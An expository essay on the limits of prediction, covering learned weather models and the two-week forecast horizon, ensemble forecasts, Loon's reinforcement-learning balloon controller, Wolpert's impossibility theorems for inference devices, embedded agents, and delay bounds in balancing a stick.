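Vonich and Hakim challenge the two-week limit with GraphCast, a machine-learning model from Google DeepMind. GraphCast takes two states of the atmosphere, six hours apart, and calculates the state six hours later. Each time the result is fed back in, the forecast extends by another six hours. GraphCast was trained on the years 1979 to 2015 of ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather from observations and a conventional model. Vonich and Hakim tested it on 2020.

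They wanted to know whether a slightly different starting state would have produced a much better forecast. A computer can trace the error in a neural network's output back to its input, and so calculate how a small change to each starting number would alter the error. The procedure had four steps:

1. Run GraphCast for two days from the ERA5 starting state.
2. Compare the forecast with what ERA5 shows actually happened, and combine all the differences into a single error, L.
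3. Change the starting state x by a small step in the direction that lowers the error. In its basic form this is x − η ∂L/∂x, where η sets the size of the step.
4. Repeat this up to 100 times, then lengthen the forecast by three days and continue from the improved starting state.

Vonich and Hakim did this for 732 starting times, two for every day of 2020, and lengthened the forecasts to 14 days. At ten days, the adjusted forecasts had on average 86% less squared error than forecasts from the original ERA5 states, and the reduction was never below 77%. The average reduction means that the typical error fell by about 63% (1 − √0.14).

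For 61 of the starting times, Vonich and Hakim used more precise arithmetic and lengthened the forecasts to 32 days. They then compared the predicted and actual departures from the seasonal average in the pressure pattern about 5 km above the ground, the quantity GraphCast predicted best. The correlation between them stayed above 0.6, a common threshold for a useful forecast, for 27.5 days and was statistically detectable until day 33.

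Nobody could have issued these forecasts at the time, because adjusting the starting state for 1 January requires the weather of the following month. The researchers fitted the starting state to 32 days of known weather, and the 27.5 days of useful skill fall entirely within that period. Their result shows that GraphCast can follow the real weather for about a month from some starting states. Vonich and Hakim leave open whether anyone could find such a state in time to use it.

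### Was the starting state closer to the truth?

An adjusted starting state can improve a forecast either because it is closer to the true state of the atmosphere or because it compensates for faults in GraphCast. Chaos makes compensation easier, because a small early change can greatly change the simulated weather later.

To separate the two explanations, Vonich and Hakim gave the adjusted starting states to Pangu-Weather, a learned model with a different design. If the adjustments had only brought the states closer to the truth, Pangu-Weather should have improved about as much as GraphCast. Its improvement peaked at day four, when its error was 21% lower, compared with 62% for GraphCast. The comparison puts Pangu-Weather at some disadvantage, because it accepts only one of GraphCast's two starting states and the researchers had to interpolate that state to a finer grid. They still conclude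 that the adjustments corrected errors in both the analysis and GraphCast.

The follow-up study *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026) strengthens the doubt. Vonich and Hakim left the starting state alone and instead made a small correction to GraphCast's internal parameters, fitted separately for each of 36 dates in 2017. Adjusting the starting state lowered the squared error over ten days by 79%, adjusting the model by 76%, and adjusting both by 80%. A good fit to the known weather therefore doesn't show whether the starting state or the model was wrong.

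They also tried accepting a change to the starting state only if it improved Pangu-Weather's forecasts as well. Under that rule, the adjusted starting states alone reduced GraphCast's typical error in the pressure pattern by 31%, compared with 79% without it. Pangu-Weather's improvement rose from 14% to 21%. So some of the original adjustment probably corrected the analysis, but much of it seems to have been specific to GraphCast.

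Correcting the model separately for each day made the fit even closer, reducing the squared error by 87%. Vonich and Hakim could not tell how much of the improvement was meaningful correction and how much was only fitting to known weather. They are now unsure whether their 30-day result is evidence for a longer intrinsic limit.

The version of GraphCast that Vonich and Hakim used has grid points one degree apart, or about 111 km at the equator, so a thunderstorm 10 km across falls between them. The model can represent the average effect of storms on large-scale weather, but not the growth of errors inside a storm, which is where the usual argument for the two-week limit begins. Vonich and Hakim therefore restrict their conclusions to large-scale weather. They also point out that GraphCast followed the real atmosphere, which contains thunderstorms, for a month, so errors that start in storms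 may have only a weak effect on large weather systems. This inference is sound only if the adjusted states were closer to the truth. If the adjustments compensated after the fact for what storms did, GraphCast could follow the weather even if the storms were unpredictable.

### What learned models leave out

A more direct test of the intrinsic limit is to start a model from almost identical states and measure how fast the simulations diverge. Selz and Craig did this with Pangu-Weather in 2023, using starting differences of 0.1% of today's uncertainty. After three days, the variance between the simulated winds had tripled, but it was still about 100,000 times smaller than in ICON. If this slow growth were realistic, forecasters could extend their forecasts indefinitely by measuring the atmosphere more precisely.

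Selz and Craig later tested six learned models, and none consistently reproduced the butterfly effect, the rapid growth of tiny errors that sets the intrinsic limit. Tiny differences did grow quickly at first in some models, including GraphCast, but the growth was spread evenly over the globe, whereas in ICON it is concentrated where it rains. In two of these learned models, the growth disappeared when the researchers used ordinary processors instead of graphics chips, so rounding errors had probably caused it.

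*Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that the cause is the training data, which omit the smallest and fastest motions. The clearest evidence comes from a set of equations by Lorenz in which 8 slow variables interact with 256 fast ones. The researchers trained 12 networks of the same design on records of this system that varied in completeness. Networks that received only widely spaced values of the slow variables made good forecasts but showed no butterfly effect. A network that received the complete record showed error growth much like the butterfly effect, but its forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse.

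Pangu-Weather shows the same trade-off. It consists of four separate networks, which advance the forecast by 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours at a time. Used alone, the 24-hour network makes useful forecasts up to 9.3 days ahead, and tiny errors in it grow slowly. The one-hour network is useful for only 2.0 days, and tiny errors grow much faster. Hassanzadeh and colleagues do not call this fast growth the real butterfly effect, partly because it does not always begin where it rains.

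The same researchers also trained a network to run the weather backwards. It reproduced past weather with useful skill up to 6.5 days back, compared with 9.1 days ahead for the forward version. Doing this with the equations of physics should be practically impossible, because friction and mixing erase information about the past, and errors grow rapidly when a computer runs those processes in reverse. The learned networks apparently represent a smoother, simpler atmosphere than the real one, which helps them forecast large-scale weather but makes them poor evidence about the intrinsic limit on prediction.

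Vonich and Hakim suggest instead that learned models lack the butterfly effect because storms affect large-scale weather less than meteorologists believe. Selz and Craig consider conventional models more reliable on this question. They see no sign so far that the missing butterfly effect harms everyday forecasts, since today's starting errors are well above the 10% level at which the effect would dominate. The omission might already matter in some rare situations, such as heavy thunderstorms over a continent.

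In *Spontaneous stochasticity amplifies even thermal noise to the largest scales of turbulence* (2024), Bandak, Eyink and co-authors report that the random motion of molecules alone can alter the largest eddies of a turbulent flow within the time an eddy takes to go round a few times. They used a shell model, which replaces the flow with a few numbers for each size of eddy. If the result holds for real air, every forecast starts with an error that even perfect instruments couldn't remove. But a shell model has no clouds, continents or rotating Earth, so it can't show how many days ahead the weather can be predicted.

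Both sides accept that the atmosphere is chaotic and that better analyses would extend today's forecasts. In conventional models, the forecast horizon stops growing at between about 12 and a little over 20 days, depending on the region and the threshold. The two sides disagree about how strongly errors in storms affect the largest weather systems in the real atmosphere. Nobody can rerun the real atmosphere with one gust changed, so the evidence has to come from models. No current model is fine enough to contain storms and also needs little enough computing to run for a month thousands of times.

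### Ensemble forecasts

Forecasters deal with this uncertainty by calculating many forecasts, called an ensemble, instead of one. They run a model repeatedly from slightly different starting states, and often also vary how it treats processes too small for its grid. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs a conventional ensemble with 50 members. If 35 of them show rain in a town on Friday, the estimated chance of rain is 70%.

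An ensemble is an approximate belief in the sense used for the office robot, a sample of possible states that stands in for the full set of probabilities. Its members must differ by the right amount. If they are too similar, the forecast will understate the uncertainty. Averaging the members cancels details on which they differ, and Vonich and Hakim cite work in which averaging extended forecast skill to about 23 days.

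Early learned models produced only a single forecast, and their training pushed it towards an average of the possible outcomes. Suppose tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to be 10 °C or 20 °C. A network trained to minimise squared error will predict 15 °C, a temperature that never occurs. On a weather map, the same averaging blurs storms and weakens extreme winds.

Several newer models avoid this by training on the continuous ranked probability score, which grades a whole ensemble. For an outcome y, and two members X and X′ drawn independently from the ensemble, the score is

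E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|,

where E stands for the average and a lower score is better. The first term penalises distance from the outcome, and the second gives credit for spread. A forecast of 15 °C from every member scores 5. If half the members predict 10 °C and half predict 20 °C, both averages are 5, so the score is 5 − 2.5 = 2.5. The network does better by showing both possibilities.

Chen and colleagues compared ECMWF's conventional ensemble with four learned ones, each of which creates its members in a different way:

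- AIFS-ENS, ECMWF's own learned ensemble, adds independent random numbers inside the network for each member.
- FourCastNet 3 adds random patterns that vary smoothly across the globe and over time.
- GenCast starts from pure noise and gradually turns it into a weather map consistent with the two previous states.
- NeuralGCM-ENS calculates large-scale winds from physics, and uses a neural network with random inputs for processes smaller than its grid.

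They analysed 50 members of each in five-day forecasts. All the forecasts started on a single date in June 2021, which is too small a sample to rank the systems. At scales of thousands of kilometres, all four spread out realistically and soon matched the conventional ensemble. At about 400 km, NeuralGCM-ENS began with less than a tenth of the conventional ensemble's spread and stayed below it throughout. The other three had about the right amount of energy in small motions, but did not transfer it to larger ones as a real atmosphere does.

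Hassanzadeh and colleagues note that forecasting centres are already bringing learned models into regular use. Results so far suggest that learned ensembles represent today's forecast uncertainty reasonably well at large scales, but they are less trustworthy at small scales. Hassanzadeh and colleagues ask whether physics missing from the training data also helps explain why learned models struggle with extremes with no precedent in the record.

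### Steering a balloon through uncertain winds

An agent that acts on a forecast can also correct its plan as the weather develops. Until it closed in 2021, Loon, a subsidiary of Google's parent Alphabet, did this with balloons that provided internet access from the stratosphere. To serve the people below, each balloon had to stay roughly above a fixed point on the ground, a task called station-keeping. The balloons could not propel themselves sideways, so they could steer only by rising or sinking to a height where the wind blew in a useful direction.

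In *Autonomous navigation of stratospheric balloons using reinforcement learning*, Bellemare, Candido and colleagues (2020) name the main difficulties as errors in the wind forecasts, too few wind measurements, and the need to decide in real time. They built their controller with reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error. Loon explains in *Drifting Efficiently Through the Stratosphere Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the trials took place in simulation, where a mistake does no harm. The training data also included altered copies of recorded data, a technique called data augmentation, so the controller practised in more varied conditions than the records contain.

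The controller received forecast winds and a measure of their uncertainty. To see why the uncertainty matters, suppose a balloon is 40 km east of its station and needs a wind towards the west. The forecast gives a westward wind of 4 m/s at one height, with a standard error of 1 m/s, and 6 m/s at another, with a standard error of 6 m/s. A controller that knew only the two best estimates would choose the stronger wind. If the errors follow a bell curve, the stronger wind has a 16% chance of blowing the wrong way, compared with about 0.003% for the weaker one. For a balloon near the edge of its permitted area, the weaker wind is usually the better choice.

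A balloon can also reduce this uncertainty by moving, because it can measure the wind at whatever height it reaches. If the stronger wind turns out to blow east, the balloon can leave that height. The detour takes time and energy, so the best choice depends on how much room for error the balloon has left.

Frequent replanning stops forecast errors from building up. If the forecast is wrong by 2 m/s, a balloon that follows a fixed plan for a day ends up 173 km from its planned position. A controller that checks the balloon's position every 15 minutes can respond after an error of 1.8 km. The controller still needs a forecast, but only one good enough to choose the next move. If it used only the wind around the balloon, it might leave a height that will become useful in an hour.

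Loon measured the share of time a balloon spent within 50 km of its station. In an evaluation before full deployment, the learned controller achieved 55.1%, against 40.5% for the system Loon's engineers had designed by hand, AI Business reports. The difference is about three and a half hours a day. Bellemare and colleagues also flew the controller in a 39-day experiment over the Pacific Ocean, where it again did better than the older system. Salvatore Candido, one of the researchers, told AI Business that the learned system also used less power.

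Even with the better controller, the balloons in the earlier evaluation were out of range about 45% of the time. Uncertainty about the wind explains only part of this. Sometimes the wind blows away from the station at every height a balloon can reach, so the balloon can't return even with a perfect forecast. To find out how much of this time is due to uncertainty, an engineer could run the same simulated flights with a controller that is given the exact winds, and see how much of the 45% remains.

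## A computer asked to predict the world that contains it

An engineer can give a simulated balloon the exact winds because the computer that calculates them is outside the simulation. A computer in the real world has to predict a world that includes its own circuits, its screen and the people who read its answers. In *Physical limits of inference*, David Wolpert (2007) proved that every such computer fails on some question about its world, however good its data and however fast its processor. The proof is short, but it is harder to say when such questions matter in practice. Computing time and memory limit a real computer further, and these limits need separate arguments.

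### Inference devices

Wolpert starts from what observing, predicting and remembering have in common. In each case, someone sets up equipment with a question in mind and later gets an answer. He calls any system used this way an inference device, whether it is a camera, a computer, or a scientist together with both.

Let U be the set of all possible histories of the universe, from beginning to end, and let u be one of them. Because the device is part of the universe, the history also settles everything about the device. Wolpert therefore describes it by two functions of u:

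- the setup X(u), which covers the question, the data and the program;
- the conclusion Y(u), which is +1 for "yes" and −1 for "no".

Each answer must occur in at least one history. A fact about the world, such as whether the sky over Greenwich is cloudy at noon, is a third function, Γ(u).

The device "weakly infers" Γ if, for every value γ that Γ can take, some setup x guarantees a correct answer to the question "Is Γ equal to γ?". This means that in every history u where X(u) = x, the conclusion Y(u) is +1 if Γ(u) = γ and −1 if not.

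Wolpert (2017), in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, gives an example with only three histories, which shows how little this demands. Applied to the weather, it looks like this:

| History | Question in the setup | Answer | Sky at noon |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | Will it be cloudy? | yes | cloudy |
| b | Will it be clear? | no | cloudy |
| c | Will it be cloudy? | no | clear |

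The device is right in all three histories, so it weakly infers the state of the sky. But the question "Will it be clear?" comes up only in a history where the sky is cloudy, so a device stuck on "no" would answer it just as well. The definition counts lucky answers as correct. It also leaves out time, so the answer may come after the event, and the same theorems cover memory, observation and prediction. These low standards make the impossibility results stronger, because a device that can't meet them can't meet a stricter definition of knowledge either.

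### The question every device gets wrong

Every device fails to infer at least one fact. To prove this, let Γ be the device's own conclusion, Y. One question about Γ is then "Is your answer 'no'?". The correct reply is always the opposite of Y, so a correct device would need Y(u) = −Y(u). Since Y is always +1 or −1, this is impossible in every history, and no setup can make the device answer correctly.

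The same argument works for a question about the state of the world. Suppose the universe is deterministic and two different states never develop into the same one. Let V be the set of all possible states of the universe at 11 a.m. in which the computer's screen shows "yes", and let V′ be the set of states that these become by noon. Before 11, someone asks the computer whether the universe will be outside V′ at noon. If the screen shows "yes" at 11, the universe is in V, so it will be in V′ at noon and the answer is wrong. If the screen shows "no", the universe is outside V and will be outside V′ at noon, so the answer is wrong again. Storing the right answer in the program doesn't help, because the screen still can't show it.

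A second computer may be able to answer the question that the first cannot. An engineer could then connect the two and add a supervisor that decides which one to consult. But the combined system is also a device with a setup and a conclusion, so there is another question that it cannot answer.

The proof assumes no particular laws of physics, so it does not depend on chaos, quantum mechanics or the speed of light. It holds even in a universe with a finite number of states, and for hypothetical computers more powerful than any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Wolpert concludes that Laplace was wrong about intellects inside the universe, because none could reliably predict everything about its future, even if the universe ran like clockwork. The theorem does not apply to an intellect outside the universe.

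### Two devices that predict each other

Wolpert's second theorem shows that two devices can't both infer each other's conclusions if their setups are independent, meaning that every setup of one can occur together with every setup of the other.

Suppose they could. The first device would then have a setup x₁ in which it correctly answers "Is the other's answer 'yes'?", which guarantees Y₁ = Y₂. The second would have a setup x₂ in which it correctly answers "Is the other's answer 'no'?", which guarantees Y₂ = −Y₁. Because the setups are independent, some history contains both x₁ and x₂. In that history Y₁ = Y₂ = −Y₁, which is impossible.

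Suppose a goalkeeper wants to dive to the side where the ball will go, and the penalty taker wants to shoot to the other side. Either might be able to predict the other perfectly, but they can't both do it. Among any number of devices with independent setups, at most one can infer all the others. This limit doesn't apply to devices whose setups depend on each other, which can sometimes infer each other.

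These results extend to control. For Wolpert, a device controls a variable only if it can force the variable to take a chosen value and correctly report that value. A device therefore infers anything it controls, so no device can fully control itself, and two devices with independent setups can't control each other.

Wolpert also considers devices that are sometimes wrong. He scores a device by the chance that it is right minus the chance that it is wrong, using the best setup for each of the two questions about the other's answer, and averages the two results. A perfect device scores 1, and a device that guesses scores 0. Suppose each device has two possible setups, and a separate fair coin toss decides between them. The scores ε₁ and ε₂ then satisfy

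ε₁ × ε₂ ≤ 1/4.

For example, both devices can score 1/2 if each answers one question perfectly and guesses on the other, which makes each device right 75% of the time.

The algebra behind this bound gives a slightly stronger one. Call the two setups of each device A and B, and let z(AB) be the chance that the answers agree when the first device has setup A and the second has setup B. Define a = z(AA) − z(BB) and b = z(AB) − z(BA). The scores are then ε₁ = ½|a + b| and ε₂ = ½|a − b|, and their sum equals the larger of |a| and |b|, which can't exceed 1. This means the two devices' success rates can't add up to more than 150%, so if one is right 90% of the time, the other is right at most 60%.

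This bound depends on the coin tosses. If every combination of setups is possible but those that cause errors are rare, both devices can be right almost every time. In one version of an example by Wolpert, both devices have their usual setup 94% of the time, and the other three combinations have a 2% chance each. Each device then answers one question about the other correctly 98% of the time, and the opposite question every time. The second theorem rules out two devices that are both certain to be right about each other, but not two that are usually right.

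### When the prediction affects the outcome

One could object that nobody needs a computer to answer a question about the opposite of its own answer. Wolpert concedes that the limits are often irrelevant, because people usually care about particular facts. He also proves that for any single fact there is a possible device that infers it, but this offers little reassurance because the device in his proof works by answering "no" in histories where "no" happens to be correct. Astronomy gives better evidence that the problem doesn't affect some facts, because a computer's prediction of an eclipse does not change the Moon's motion.

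A computer may be unable to correctly predict an outcome that depends on its prediction. Suppose an engineer connects a lamp to the computer so that the lamp is on when the screen shows "no" and off when it shows "yes", then asks the computer whether the lamp will be on. Either answer will be wrong. The first computer cannot remove this uncertainty, but a second computer that knows the circuit and the first computer's program can, as long as its own answer does not affect the lamp.

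A person who reads a prediction of what they will choose and wants to prove it wrong behaves like the lamp. Philosophers and scientists had discussed such cases long before Wolpert. In 1950, Karl Popper argued that even in a world of classical physics, a calculating machine couldn't predict all of its own future states. In 1960, the brain scientist Donald MacKay argued that if someone is told a prediction based on the earlier state of their brain, they have no reason to treat it as inevitable, because believing it changes that state. In 1995, Thomas Breuer proved a related result about measurement, that an observer can't distinguish all the present states of a system that contains the observer.

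Wolpert calls earlier work on self-prediction informal, and he rejects the claim that a prediction can't allow for the effect of its own announcement. Control engineers routinely design systems that do something similar. Suppose an app announces that a share p of drivers will use a bridge tomorrow and, because drivers dislike crowds, the actual share is 0.8 − 0.6p. An announcement of 80% brings only 32% of drivers to the bridge, but an announcement of 50% comes true, because 0.8 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.5.

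The app can find the correct announcement without the formula by announcing each day the share it counted the day before. Its announcements then run 80%, 32%, 61%, 44%, 54% and so on, and settle at 50%. This method can fail if drivers react more strongly, but a correct announcement still exists whenever the actual share changes smoothly with the announced one. No correct announcement exists for the lamp because it jumps between on and off. Pedestrians can respond to a robot gradually or abruptly, so its designer has to find out how they react.

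### Limits that come from computing

Wolpert's theorems would apply even to an infinitely fast computer. Real computers take time, so an agent can have all the data it needs and still not know the answer. Wolpert gives the example of someone who hears the product of two huge prime numbers. The product determines the two primes, but a person without enough computing power can't work them out.

Some questions have no general method of solution. In 1936, Alan Turing proved that no program can decide, for every possible program and input, whether the program will ever stop. The same limit applies to any system that can run every possible program. One example is the Game of Life, published by John Conway in 1970, which consists of a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. At each step, a living cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if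 exactly three are. People have built working computers out of patterns in this grid, so no method can tell for every starting pattern whether it will eventually die out, even though the rules are simple and involve no chance.

Unlike the chaos of a pinball, undecidability can prevent prediction even when the initial data are exact. In 1990, the physicist Cristopher Moore described an idealised particle whose path through a field of forces can imitate a Turing machine. Even if the particle's starting position is known exactly, no general method can determine where it will eventually go.

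A robot rarely has to answer questions about what will eventually happen. To find the state of one cell in the Game of Life k steps from now, a computer needs the present states of (2k + 1)² cells, which is 9 cells for one step and about 4 million for a thousand. The calculation can be long, but it always ends. Real machines also have finite memory, and a closed system with finitely many states must eventually repeat itself if it follows fixed rules with no randomness. A computer could in principle check every state, but a system of only 300 bits has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ of them, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

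Speed imposes another limit. Wolpert, in *On the Computational Capabilities of Physical Systems Part II*, reports a proof that no computer can be sure of predicting every external system's future before it happens, even when given the system's state. A simple argument leads to the same conclusion for a computer simulating the whole universe, including itself. Suppose it starts at noon and runs twice as fast as the universe. At 1 p.m. it would hold the state of the universe at 2 p.m. That state includes the computer itself, which by then would hold the state at 4 p.m., and so on. Its memory at 1 p.m. would therefore have to contain an endless series of later states.

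Both arguments still allow a computer to predict part of the world faster than events unfold, if it can simplify that part. Weather models do this every day by representing the atmosphere only coarsely.

Planning under uncertainty can also require too much computation. In a POMDP, the formal setting for problems like the office robot's, a plan has to specify an action for every sequence of observations the agent might receive. With two possible actions and two possible observations at each step, a ten-step plan requires 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 choices between the two actions, so there are 2¹⁰²³, or about 9 × 10³⁰⁷, possible plans.

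Clever methods don't have to check every plan, but in 1987 Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved that finding the best plan over a finite number of steps is PSPACE-hard. This means it is at least as hard as every problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Nobody knows a method that solves every case quickly. In 1999, Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved that the problem is undecidable if the number of steps is unlimited. No algorithm can determine, for every such problem, whether some plan succeeds with more than a given probability.

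These results describe the hardest cases, and most of them concern exact answers. Many planners value a reward less the later it comes. If each step of delay reduces a reward's value by 5%, and no step earns more than 1 unit, the rewards after the first 100 steps are worth at most 0.95¹⁰⁰/0.05 ≈ 0.12 units, out of a possible total of 20. A planner that ignores them loses at most 0.6% of that total. If later rewards count in full and there is no deadline, Madani and colleagues' result rules out even a general method for approximate answers, but a designer only needs a method that works for the problem at hand.

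File compression is a useful comparison, suggested by a reader's comment on *Embedded World-Models*, an online essay about agents inside the worlds they model. No program can shorten every file without losing information. There are 1,024 ten-bit files but only 1,023 shorter ones, so at least two would have the same compressed version. Compression still works in practice because real files contain patterns. Another reader gives the example of chess, where no computer can search every line of play to the end, but looking a limited number of moves ahead and estimating how good the resulting positions are works well.

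### A model smaller than the world

*Embedded World-Models* belongs to a series by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California. They observe that theories of rational action usually treat the agent like someone playing a video game. The player is separate from the game, affects it only through the controls, and could in principle keep a complete model of it in mind. An embedded agent is smaller than its world and made of the same material. It has to reason about itself, and the world can damage or alter it.

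According to the essay, such an agent can't hold an exact model of its environment or think through the consequences of every possible action. A reader objects that this may not necessarily be true, and the objection has some merit if "model" means a set of laws. For example, the rules of the Game of Life fit into two sentences, and an agent inside that world could store them.

A robot usually cannot store an exact record of the world's present state, because an agent with n bits of memory can distinguish at most 2ⁿ states of its surroundings. A gram of water contains about 10²³ atoms, so a robot with a terabyte of memory has one bit for roughly every 12 billion atoms. Unless the surroundings are extremely regular, the robot has to treat many different states as the same, which makes its model strictly false even if every sensor works perfectly.

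A false model causes trouble when the agent updates its beliefs, because the standard method assumes that one of the agent's candidate models is true. Suppose a door is open half the time, but the robot considers only two possibilities, that it is open 30% or 60% of the time. It starts out undecided and then finds the door open on 50 of 100 visits. The odds in favour of the 60% model are now

(0.6/0.3)⁵⁰ × (0.4/0.7)⁵⁰ ≈ 794 to 1.

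The robot assigns 99.9% probability to a model that is wrong by ten percentage points, and more visits will raise that probability without reducing the error. Designers can reduce this risk by checking whether any of the candidates fits the observations, not only which one fits best.

How much a false model matters depends on the agent's goal. A thermostat can keep a room at 20 °C without any record of the furniture, because the temperature already reflects any effect the furniture has. Loon's balloons likewise managed with imperfect wind forecasts. One reader of *Embedded World-Models* cites a theorem by Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. The reader infers that unless an agent's model matches the world exactly, the agent will choose worse actions than it could, which is too strong for most goals.

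Another reader suggests switching between several simplified models, each suited to a different problem. A delivery robot could choose its route with a street map that leaves out people, and avoid collisions with a detailed model of the few metres around it. Both models would be false, but each would contain enough information for its task.

### Why a small agent should keep learning

An agent whose model is too small for its world may do better if it keeps changing the model. Suppose the robot checks a door once a minute. The door is open at 90% of the checks from 8 a.m. to 8 p.m. and at 10% during the other twelve hours. The robot has no clock and can store only one number, its estimate of the chance that the door is open.

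The best fixed estimate is 50%, which gives an average squared error of 0.25 if an open door counts as 1 and a closed door as 0. If the robot moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards each new observation, the error falls to about 0.10. The estimate never settles, but it tracks changes in the door's behaviour through the day. A larger robot with a clock and enough memory to store two numbers could reduce the error to 0.09 and then stop learning. But in a more complex world, it would encounter other patterns it had no room to store, such as holidays or new staff.

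In 2024, Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton proposed this idea as the big world hypothesis. It holds that the world is much bigger than the agent, so the agent may lack the capacity to learn a single best solution and should keep adapting an approximate one. *The Need for a Big World Simulator* (Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues, 2024) describes the agent's task as taking in, keeping and discarding the right information. It argues that existing simulated tests of continual learning change in unnatural ways and don't represent a small agent in a big world well.

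Researchers often make an agent smaller than its world by artificially limiting what it can store or compute. Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger!*, object that such limits are arbitrary and reduce the benefit of building larger agents. They instead place the agent inside a mathematical world like the Game of Life, which can run any algorithm and applies the same local rule everywhere. The agent is a finite region of this world, with cells for input, memory and output. They prove that, from the agent's point of view, the rest of the world is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) with infinitely many states, however large the agent is.

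Lewandowski and colleagues also propose a goal for such an agent, called interactivity. An agent scores highly if its future behaviour is complex but can be predicted from its past experience. An agent that repeats one action for ever scores poorly because its behaviour is too simple, and so does one that acts on coin tosses, because its experience doesn't help to predict what it will do. The agent therefore has to keep finding new behaviour that it can learn to predict, and divide its limited capacity between making its behaviour more complex and predicting it better.

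In practice, they measure this by comparing the prediction errors of an agent that keeps learning with those of one that has stopped. In their experiments, ordinary deep neural networks had difficulty sustaining their interactivity. Deep linear networks, whose layers only multiply and add, did better, and their interactivity rose as they grew larger. This is surprising, because a stack of linear layers can't represent anything that a single linear layer can't. Apparently, a network that can represent complicated patterns can't necessarily keep learning new ones.

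The test is synthetic, and the agent produces the changes it has to learn. Interactivity also rewards continued learning by design, so an agent that stops learning must do badly. A robot with a narrow job in a stable building might lose little if it stopped learning. The experiments suggest that extra capacity alone may not keep a robot's model up to date in a changing building.

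## Balancing a stick when information arrives late

Sensors, computers and motors all take time, so a robot always acts on slightly old information. This delay does little harm if errors stay the same size in the meantime, but much more if they grow by themselves, as they do when someone balances a stick upright on their palm. *Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing* (Leong and Doyle, 2016) uses this task to show that delay and instability together limit how steady the stick can be.

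Their model stick has all its weight at the top, at a height l above the hand. A real stick of uniform thickness falls like a model stick two-thirds as long, so the 1 m stick in the calculations below corresponds to a real one of 1.5 m. If the hand stays still, a small lean grows in proportion to e^(pt), where t is the time and

p = √(g/l),

with g = 9.81 m/s² for gravity. For a 1 m stick p is 3.13 per second, so the lean doubles every 0.22 seconds. For a 25 cm stick p is 6.26 per second, and the lean doubles every 0.11 seconds. This is why a short stick is harder to balance than a long one. The weight of the stick matters much less. Leong and Doyle calculate that balancing a 20 kg gym bar is hardly more difficult than balancing a light stick, except that the person's arms get tired.

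The stick's tilt grows exponentially, as small errors do in pinball, but its motion is not chaotic. The stick falls in a simple way, and a hand can stop the fall if it moves in time.

### The smallest possible amplification

Leong and Doyle take 0.3 seconds as a typical delay between a change in the stick's position and the hand's response. Most of this delay comes from vision. The eyes also misjudge the stick's position slightly, and each time the hand responds to such an error, it moves the stick unnecessarily.

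Suppose the error swings back and forth at a steady frequency. The stick then sways at the same frequency, and the size of the sway divided by the size of the error is the amplification. Leong and Doyle prove that, for any controller that keeps the stick up, the amplification at the worst frequency is at least

e^(pT),

where T is the delay.

| Delay | 1 m stick | 25 cm stick |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 1.4 | 1.9 |
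| 0.2 s | 1.9 | 3.5 |
| 0.3 s | 2.6 | 6.5 |
| 0.5 s | 4.8 | 22.9 |

With a delay of 0.3 seconds, an error of 1 mm at the worst frequency makes a 1 m stick sway by at least 2.6 mm, and a 25 cm stick by at least 6.5 mm. Cutting the stick to a quarter of its length has the same effect as doubling the delay.

The proof has three steps:

1. Imagine a sensing error that grows as e^(pt), exactly as a falling stick's lean does. A controller that ignored this apparent motion would also let a real stick fall, so it has to cancel the motion completely. It therefore moves the real stick just as far in the opposite direction, and the amplification for this error is exactly 1.
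2. The response comes T seconds late, and by then the error has grown by a factor of e^(pT). To keep up, the controller and stick together must amplify each reading by e^(pT), apart from the delay.
3. A theorem about stable systems says that they can't amplify a growing signal more than they amplify the worst steady oscillation. Delay shifts a steady oscillation in time but doesn't change its size, so some steady oscillation is amplified by at least e^(pT).

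The proof assumes only that the controller is linear (doubling its input doubles its output) and keeps the stick up. Extra computing power therefore can't lower the bound unless it also shortens the delay. The proof doesn't cover nonlinear controllers, such as one that ignores small errors, but they can't respond to a push before information about it arrives either. If a gust hits a 1 m stick, the resulting fall grows about 2.6-fold in the first 0.3 seconds, whatever the controller does afterwards.

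A controller could use an old reading to calculate where the stick is now. But the calculation multiplies the error in the reading by the same factor of 2.6, and it leaves out any push since the reading. It also relies on a model of the stick and the hand, and the bound limits how wrong that model can be. By a standard result in control theory, a controller can be sure to tolerate a model error of at most one divided by its worst-case amplification. With a delay of 0.3 seconds, this limit is about 39% for the 1 m stick and 15% for the 25 cm stick.

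Reducing the amplification at some frequencies increases it at others. Engineers call this the waterbed effect, because pushing down one side of a waterbed raises the other. Leong and Doyle prove it by averaging the logarithm of the amplification over all frequencies, with more weight on slow oscillations. This average is at least pT. For the 1 m stick, half the weight is on frequencies below 0.5 Hz. If a controller holds the amplification at 1 in that range, the typical amplification at higher frequencies must be at least 2.6², or about 6.5. In an example Leong and Doyle plot, the amplification peaks between 1 and 2 Hz, the same range in which sticks oscillate when people balance them.

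### Watching the wrong part of the stick

The bound of e^(pT) applies if the person watches the top of the model stick, or a point two-thirds of the way up a real one. Looking higher doesn't change the bound, but looking lower raises it.

A stick can fall while one point on it stays still, because the hand moves one way as the top moves the other. Someone who sees only that point can't tell that the stick is falling. If the point is at height h, this hidden motion grows at the rate

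q = √(g/(l − h)),

and the bound becomes

e^(pT) × (q + p)/(q − p).

The extra factor is largest when q is close to p, because the hidden motion then closely resembles the fall the controller has to stop. At the midpoint, h = l/2 and q = √2 × p, so the factor is (√2 + 1)/(√2 − 1), or about 5.8.

| Point watched | Extra factor | Bound for a 1 m stick, 0.3 s delay |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 1 | 2.6 |
| Three-quarters of the way up | 3 | 7.7 |
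| Midpoint | 5.8 | 14.9 |
| A quarter of the way up | 13.9 | 35.6 |
| The hand | no limit | no limit |

The last row is for a very light stick, which hardly pushes on the hand, so the hand's position reveals nothing about the stick.

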